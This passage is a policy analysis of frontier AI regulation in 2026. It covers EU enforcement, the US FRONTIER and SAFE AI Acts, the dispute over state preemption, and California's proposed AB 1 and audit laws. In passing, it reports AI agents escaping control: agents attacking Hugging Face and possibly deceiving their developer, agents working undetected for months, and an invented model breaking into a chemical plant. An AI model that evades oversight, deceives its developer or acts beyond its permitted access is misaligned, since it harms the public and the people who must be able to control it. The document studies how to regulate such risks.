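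OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The Commission confirmed this to the news site Euractiv and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The code's five-day deadline applies only to a "serious" breach, so it doesn't settle the question.

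The office also relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently. Until it can, the AI Office's channels for complaints and whistleblowers may help the office spot false statements.

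As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and that formal investigations could begin that month.

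## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over state laws

Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier developers to publish risk plans or report incidents. Its members proposed several in 2026, and the hardest question has been whether a federal law would replace the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which is called preemption, or add to them.

### The Great American AI Act draft

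Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have required large developers to write and follow a risk plan and let licensed independent verification organizations check their work. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face these checks twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

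Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace all three state frontier laws. General laws would have remained in force, as would rules for products already in use, such as companion chatbots.

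Trahan's office called the arrangement "cooperative federalism" and compared it to the Clean Air Act. State attorneys general could have received companies' confidential reports and enforced the federal rules, so that the public would not depend on one federal agency. The comparison only partly fits, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits for factories, while the draft would have barred stricter state rules for model development.

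House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Groups representing industry, labor and civil society opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the draft's frontier rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of developer, and each adds duties to those of the tier below. All three tiers cover only developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

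| Tier | Finances over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Risk plan, annual audit, registration and internal-use summaries |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

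The spending test would cover some companies that state laws do not. A start-up that had spent $4 billion on AI and earned $90 million over three years would need a risk plan under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53, which requires plans only from companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If the start-up had earned only $40 million over those three years, neither law would require a plan.

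A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This makes little sense for computing power, because the under secretary would have to consider advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

### The risk plan and its updates

A large developer would have to publish its plan within a year of the bill's enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The plan's nine subjects mostly follow California's ten, but they don't include a description of the company's safeguards. The bill mentions safeguards only in requiring the plan to explain how the company reviews them and how outsiders test them. Managing the risks of internal use is not a separate subject either, though the plan must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally.

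The under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for these plans, and would have to review them every year. No California agency has this power. A federal regulation could, for instance, require companies to state each threshold as a test result, so a plan to consider results case by case would no longer comply. It is less clear that the under secretary could set the level of each threshold.

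As in California, companies would review their plans at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. The under secretary would write criteria for what counts as material, and those criteria could determine whether a company must explain a decision to test its models half as often.

One remaining weakness is that a review leading to no change would produce no public record. Another is that the 30-day deadline applies only to the justification for a change, whereas California's also covers the new text. A company could therefore explain a change in June and argue that it had until its next annual deadline to publish the revised plan.

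The bill is stricter than SB 53 about redactions and more lenient about false statements. A company that removed material from a published document would have to send the under secretary the complete version, so a federal official could judge whether the removal was justified. The bill's ban on false statements covers only transparency reports, and only statements that the company knows are inaccurate or misleading, while SB 53's ban is broader on both counts.

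### The annual audit and the ongoing assessment

The annual audit closely follows Illinois's, but it checks compliance only with the company's risk plan, not with the rules on transparency reports or internal-use summaries. The federal text gives the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials, so the auditor could clearly interview employees, which Illinois left uncertain.

Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether their plan and safeguards were good enough, which neither the federal audit nor Illinois's audit covers. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each.

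Suppose a model is expected to bring $60 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion (0.02 × $1 trillion), so a verifier who compared only these two figures could find the risk acceptable. If the chance were 8%, the expected loss would be $80 billion and the model would fail this test. Real cases would be much harder because nobody can measure these probabilities well. The bill also leaves open whether a company's profits count as benefits, how to value lives, and whether an irreversible disaster should count for more.

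The verifier would send a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. If new evidence undermined an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days.

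However, no clause clearly requires the company to make the corrections. It could be fined for responding late or misrepresenting what it had done, but apparently not for replying on time and honestly that it planned to do very little. Without an emergency, the government could demand another assessment.

A company would still choose its own verifier, although the verifier's license would depend on its independence from the AI industry. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This should attract more organizations to the work, but it would remove one reason to be careful. The main remaining incentive would be keeping the license. The under secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the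 verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

### Incidents, penalties and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would cover many more incidents than the state laws. Developers would have to report losing control of a model or the theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified, whether or not the agents had deceived the company. Each of the more than 80 losses of control that Bonta alleges might also have required a report. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York.

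Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, also wanted containment rules after the Hugging Face attack. Requiring developers to report escapes to the government does not directly prevent them.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California's SB 53, but each day counts as a separate violation. SB 53 does not specify whether violations are counted daily. The U.S. attorney general and those of participating states could seek these penalties and ask a court to order compliance.

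The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding based on current facts. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds unless Congress expressly allowed it.

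### What the July bill would have done to state laws

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. This is narrower than the June draft, which covered model development in general. But the June draft's freeze on new state obligations would have ended after three years, while the July version has no end date.

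The word "new" is ambiguous, and a state could argue that it exempts obligations that existed before the federal law. The sponsors meant otherwise, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing such obligations as well as from adopting them.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules has no delayed start, so it would presumably have applied as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal duty to publish a risk plan would have begun up to a year later. In the meantime, a company could have withdrawn its Californian plan without yet owing a federal one. Congress could easily avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties began.

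States would have kept their general laws and their rules on the use of AI, the protection of minors and state purchasing. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably have survived because it relies on general laws. SB 53's protections for employees might have survived too, because the three preempted areas concern what developers disclose and report. The federal bill has no such protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized both the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

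Others saw progress, including Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that promotes AI auditing. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the narrower preemption and strong audits.

### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, Trahan released revisions that would keep stronger state laws and let federal officials order companies to correct problems. Under the second change, a company could no longer acknowledge a verifier's recommendation and then ignore it, which was the main weakness of the July assessments. But the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

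Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. It includes risk plans, incident reports, penalties and emergency powers. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wanted room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

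A fuller discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest federal proposal so far. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

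Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait at the current pace of AI progress.

### The Senate talks and where the bills stand

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have imposed a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws.

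Under a duty of care, a company's own plan would not determine whether it had done enough. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

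*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators had not published any text by September 14. Later that month, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described another measure, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

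| Proposal | Main check on developers | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Verification twice a year | Three-year freeze on rules for model development | The FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Audits, assessments and emergency orders | Replaces rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | In the House, with Trahan now backing a revision |
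| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Assessments, with power to order corrections | Keeps stronger state laws | No formal support from Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators and federal standards | Keeps stronger state laws | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before release | Keeps stronger state laws | Newly introduced |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Duty of care and power to block models | Overrides them | No known text |

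None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that committees had approved eleven AI bills but none had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. That is a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

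### One national rule or a federal floor

Supporters of preemption argue that a single rule would be clearer and cost companies less. Representative Scott Peters warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

That patchwork does not yet exist for catastrophic risk. The three state laws share most of their text, and a company can satisfy them largely by following the strictest version of each rule. Complying with future laws could cost much more. If ten states each required a separate $3 million audit, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 6% of it on audits, and the auditors might disagree. Small developers have less to gain from preemption, because the state laws already exempt them from most of these duties.

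A federal agency also has advantages that no state can match, including access to classified knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons. These advantages are a reason for the federal government to test models, but not a reason to stop New York from requiring faster incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act is itself the best evidence for letting states experiment with AI laws. Its audit clause borrows heavily from Illinois's, and its 72-hour deadline and registration system resemble New York's. Congress would have had much less to copy if it had already barred such laws. It had the chance to do so in July 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

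States can also correct their mistakes sooner than Congress can. New York replaced most of the RAISE Act within about three months of its signing. If Congress adopted a poor definition and barred the states from using a better one, developers might operate under the poor definition for years.

A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) asked Senate leaders for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By that measure, the July FRONTIER Act was mixed. It would have improved incident reporting and outside assessment, but narrowed the ban on false statements and prevented states from going further.

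Companies may also favor a national law because they expect to influence it. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared it would prevent stronger rules.

A federal minimum seems the better choice while nobody knows which disclosure rules work best. Developers would still face the cost of duplicate rules, but states could reduce it by accepting federal reports and audits that meet their own standards. SB 53 already lets California do this for incident reports.

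### The executive order and the courts

President Donald Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order suggested arguing that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. Trump also told the commerce secretary to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

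The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge. There is no known lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

The argument that SB 53 unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce looks weak. The Constitution limits a state's power to pass laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or that burden national trade far more than their local benefits justify. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. A developer could still argue that writing a separate risk plan for each state is harder than raising pigs separately for each state's market. That argument would be stronger if state laws began to conflict.

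Compelled speech is a more serious issue. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are relatively tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their products. They are less tolerant of laws that make a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

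A developer could argue that which AI dangers are catastrophic, and how much risk is acceptable, are also matters of opinion. California could reply that a risk plan describes the company's own procedures, and that SB 53 lets the company choose its thresholds. This vagueness weakens the law but may help it in court. Release dates, test results and outside participation in assessments are much closer to ordinary facts.

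xAI has raised the issue against a different Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. That decision offers some reassurance to California, but a summary of training data involves less judgment than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

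Preemption would not resolve the First Amendment dispute. The amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a developer could make much the same argument against the FRONTIER Act's risk plans and transparency reports.

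## California's proposals to add standards and outside evaluators

Less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom ordered a state agency to work out how to strengthen it. The agency reported in November 2026, and on December 7 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite much of the law. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature's session does not begin in earnest until January 4, 2027. SB 53 applies unchanged unless AB 1 becomes law.

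### Newsom's order

California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, after the summer's attacks by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that he was also acting because people had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, leaders of some AI companies were asking for stricter rules, and he did not expect the president or Congress to act. He also noted that some agents had worked undetected for months.

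The order told the Government Operations Agency to advise by November 16 on whether changes to state law would be feasible and effective, including at least these four:

- requiring large developers to have independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that the state has designated, on site to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of risk plans, transparency reports and risk assessments;
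- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would check on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those of 2026.

Newsom could not make these changes himself, because only the legislature can amend SB 53.

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. That bill would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. In a July 2025 draft of SB 53, legislators asked developers only to disclose whether they had kept the ability to shut a model down, according to the California State Assembly. The ten subjects in the final law do not mention it.

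### What the agency recommended

The state released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

Most of the recommendations address gaps in disclosures that companies write themselves. SB 53 gives readers no common standard for judging whether a company's rules are good enough. The agency wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This goes further than Newsom's question about standards that a verification organization considered adequate, which would have left much of the decision to private bodies.

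Companies also choose which evidence to show. The agency therefore recommends independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. This would cover the months before a release, when SB 53 requires no public report on the model. The agency is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. It wants companies to reveal more about their progress toward this and the state to have the power to cap it.

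Finally, the agency recommends wider incident reporting and a tested way to shut models down. Companies would write containment protocols and have outsiders verify them, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Outside verification matters because a company may believe a procedure works without having tested it under realistic conditions. But even a good procedure would be of little use once other people had downloaded a model's weights, since the developer could shut down only the copies it controlled.

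The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions from supporters. In it, AVERI noted that the agency would count a company as large if it invested heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, praised the section on verification but noted that the agency had left the legislature to decide who selects the evaluators and who pays them. Those choices will strongly affect the evaluators' independence.

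### The two audit laws already signed

Newsom had already signed two laws on AI audits in early September. Neither requires a developer to be audited. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for designating verification organizations, and AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors.

The case for both laws is that outsiders can find things a company has no reason to reveal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) gives an example from the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied other airlines with its booking software. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended the practice, saying it was the commercial reason for building the system.

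The committee described verification organizations as "super-auditors". Under the version of SB 813 it analyzed in July, an ordinary auditor would check whether a system met the minimum requirements of state law. A verification organization could also assess the system against an advanced safety standard, which would cover whether safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. Illinois's audit checks only whether a developer follows the law and its own risk plan.

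Under the July version, a seven-member commission would have written these standards and reviewed them at least once a year. It would have had seats for large and small businesses, academia, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to set criteria for verification organizations.

Companies have some legal incentive to volunteer for an audit under SB 813. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, according to Moses. A developer could use a favorable assessment in its defense, but a court could still find that it had been careless. The incentive is weakest for developers that expect a bad result, and the public most needs to know about those developers.

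AB 1405 requires auditors to join a register, which begins in 2029 and comes with rules on their independence and reporting, according to Moses. Newsom told the agency to finish its preparations and start carrying out its duties by December 1, 2027. That should help, but he cannot use an executive order to bring forward a duty that the legislature has placed on private auditors.

Under a 2025 version of AB 1405 that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, a registered auditor could share a client's confidential information only in certain cases, such as in response to a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry. Such a rule protects trade secrets and still lets the state find out what an auditor knows, but it does much less to inform the public, which cannot issue subpoenas.

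### How AB 1 would change SB 53

AB 1 would rename SB 53 the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. AB 1's sponsors are Attorney General Bonta and two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI. The table draws on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on the bill's text.

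| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | 10^25 |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Risk assessment | Developers describe their approach | Developers must assess a model before internal use and before release |
| Outside evaluators | Large developers describe any they use | The state assigns evaluators who work inside large developers |
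| Losses of control | Reportable mainly when someone dies or is injured | Reportable if they resemble those of summer 2026 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Warning when lives are at risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

The new computing threshold matches the European Union's. The ten thousand processors that would take about four months to reach California's current threshold would reach the new one in about 12 days, so the law would cover many more models. Bauer-Kahan reserves the strongest duties for large developers. Her spending test, like the FRONTIER Act's, would count start-ups with large budgets and little revenue as large developers, while SB 53 treats them as small.

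AB 1 would keep the published risk plan but require more of the work behind it. Using a model internally without first assessing it would itself break the law, closing the gap in SB 53's rule on internal-use summaries. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. This change in definition would probably widen the scope of the risk plan, the transparency report and the internal-use summary, since all three concern catastrophic risk.

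AB 1 would change incident reporting for Fernhill AI, the invented developer whose model broke into a chemical plant. Fernhill discovered the break-in at 2 p.m. on August 10. Under AB 1, it would have to warn an authority by 3 p.m. that day and report to the government by 2 p.m. on August 11, two weeks sooner than SB 53 requires. The reporting duty would probably also apply if the model had kept accurate logs, a case SB 53 covers only if someone is hurt.

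The state, not the developer, would assign the embedded evaluators, which would remove the main conflict of interest in Illinois's audits. But evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that danger, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

How much the public benefits will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Anthropic proposed a useful approach in June 2026, which the Assembly committee reproduced. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and ask questions. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the analysis, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement with the company's main claims. It could publish any concerns, including about the company's conduct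 during the review, as long as it did not reveal trade secrets. If California's evaluators reported only to the state, officials would learn far more than they do now, but readers of a risk plan would still have to take the company's word for most of it.

AB 1 would also change enforcement. SB 53 relies on the attorney general to sue after a violation, whereas AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue orders during an incident. The bill has its own section on penalties. The size of those penalties matters because SB 53's maximum of $1 million is only 1% of the yearly research spending of the smallest developer AB 1 would classify as "large". Bauer-Kahan would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

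### SB 27's monthly report

Senator Josh Becker introduced another bill, SB 27, on the same day. It would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

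This would give readers a regular measure of what a company does, which risk plans rarely contain. If a developer that called safety its highest priority used 3% of its computing power to reduce risks in March and 2% in April, anyone could ask why. But the categories would need careful definitions. A company that trained a model to find software flaws could call the work defensive research or product development, and that choice might change the percentage more than a real shift in priorities would.

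### The argument for changing the law now

Supporters mainly argue that companies should not evaluate themselves. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to move quickly with the legislature. Bauer-Kahan points out that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports.

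Competition is another reason. According to White, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told reporters that companies neglect basic safety practices because they fear falling behind. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI among AB 1's supporters and reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will back the bill. These are personal views and do not commit their employers.

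Anthropic's leadership has also moved toward binding rules. In 2024, the company thought it was too early to know what a testing system should look like. By June 2026, according to the Assembly committee, Amodei wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block a model's release.

The advocacy group ARI had made a similar argument in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It wanted any federal version of the law to let agencies turn the industry's best existing commitments into enforceable minimum standards. Officials would not have to invent untested safeguards, but the approach would work badly if companies responded by publishing fewer commitments.

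### Objections

Many in the industry would prefer less regulation. Technology trade associations opposed even the voluntary SB 813, according to the committee. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reported that in October, AI founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. But in November, the Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition that had opposed audits in SB 53, asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). For at least some companies, then, the dispute is now partly about whether the state or federal government should write the rules.

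One can also argue that disclosure has not had enough time. Ziosi and co-authors, including Cuéllar, who co-led the original California Report, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter policies. Much of that evidence has not arrived yet. The first annual reviews, the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations on definitions are all due around the turn of the year. Bauer-Kahan proposed a new computing threshold before the department's deadline.

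This is a good reason for legislators to read those documents before they settle the details of AB 1, but it doesn't justify leaving the definition of an incident unchanged, because waiting will not produce reports that the law does not require. The case for outside evaluators is incomplete. Zhu's study and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex have shown that readers struggle to check companies' promises from published documents, but nobody has yet shown that state-assigned evaluators would do much better. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of such audits.

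As with Illinois's audits, cost should not be a serious obstacle for the largest companies. Five evaluators at $500,000 each would take 2.5% of yearly research spending at a company just above the $100 million threshold, and a far smaller share at the leading ones. The lower computing threshold could be harder on small developers, which would have to assess their models and report incidents without a large compliance staff. Mowshowitz expects critics to claim that the bills favor the leading companies, but replies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face the heaviest restrictions. This reply holds for the strongest duties, but not for those that apply to every frontier developer.

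Secrecy is a harder problem because evaluators inside a company might see unreleased models, security weaknesses and research plans worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The state could reduce the risk of leaks by vetting evaluators and keeping sensitive material on the company's premises, as Illinois allows for its auditors. But each restriction gives a company a way to obstruct an evaluator it dislikes, so someone other than the company would need to settle disputes over access.

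The state may also lack enough staff. Placing five evaluators at each of the twelve developers in Zhu's study would take 60 people, while the unit that enforces the European rules had 36 in July. California could hire private evaluators, but its criteria for designating verification organizations aren't due until May. The Office of Emergency Services would also need enough expertise to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to order a company to contain an incident. A mistaken order could interrupt services that hospitals or businesses depend on, and a late one might be useless. AB 1 includes a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could help if the legislature funds it well.

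Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 but says it has technical problems that legislators need to fix. They have time, because California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, and an earlier start would normally require a two-thirds vote, according to Moses. If AB 1 passes in 2027 and takes effect on the usual schedule, SB 53's current rules will govern a second full year of risk plans and reviews.

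## What a public disclosure and its yearly update should contain

Governments and companies increasingly agree that frontier developers should publish risk plans. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found the beginnings of a consensus, although governments still disagree about definitions and which companies to cover. They have made less progress on how precise a plan must be for outsiders to learn anything from it.

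### How detailed a plan should be

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a short list of duties, including a public risk plan, a system card for each model, and self-certification that the developer follows its plan. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. In the American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 report, John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Ziosi and co-authors leave the level of detail open, but expect California's early choice to affect how the state manages AI risk for years.

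By June 2026, Anthropic was describing transparency alone as "no longer sufficient" in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) set out what a federal law should require. A company's plan would have to identify the models it covers, the tests and standards behind each risk evaluation, and the executive mainly accountable for carrying it out. The company would also have to certify its compliance to a government agency every year and publish a risk report at least every six months.

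Anthropic's proposal also contains a good general standard for how much to publish. Someone who reads only the public version of a risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has all the company's information. A short report could meet this standard better than a long one. An outside evaluator with access to both the public version and the confidential evidence could check whether a report meets it, but the public couldn't.

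ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers alone should not set the safety standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's federal blueprint, arguing that its main requirements, including comparable transparency reports and outside audits, depend on earlier steps that the blueprint leaves out. For example, readers cannot compare two companies' results until both companies agree to run the same test.

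The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* would extend disclosure to the values built into a model, the sources of its training data and tests for bias. Parents and customers may want this information, but it would be better in a separate document, because including it in a risk plan would make the sections on catastrophic risk harder to find.

AI changes quickly, which is a good reason not to write a particular test score into a statute that legislators might take a year to correct. A company can revise its own plan in a day if it explains why, so the speed of change does not justify leaving scores out of the plan. Legislators could therefore require every company to state its thresholds precisely without choosing those thresholds for it.

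### Boilerplate in company reports

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, look for lessons in US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, which require public companies to give investors important information about their business. They argue that standardized financial disclosure helped create strong securities markets, and that standardized AI disclosure could build trust and speed up adoption.

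Securities rules require public companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and many responded with long lists that would fit almost any business. In 2020 the SEC told companies to add a summary of no more than two pages if their list ran to more than 15, and to put generic risks at the end under a separate heading.

Generic warnings can also mislead. Yahoo learned in December 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. For almost two years afterward, it told investors in its reports only that data breaches might happen. The SEC fined its successor company $35 million in 2018. An AI developer would repeat Yahoo's mistake if it wrote that a model "could" evade oversight when one of its models already had.

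The one-line cigarette warning of 1966, which Bommasani and colleagues discuss, had a different weakness. It was the same on every brand, so it didn't help smokers compare brands. A risk plan has the same problem if a competitor could adopt its sentences by changing only the company's name.

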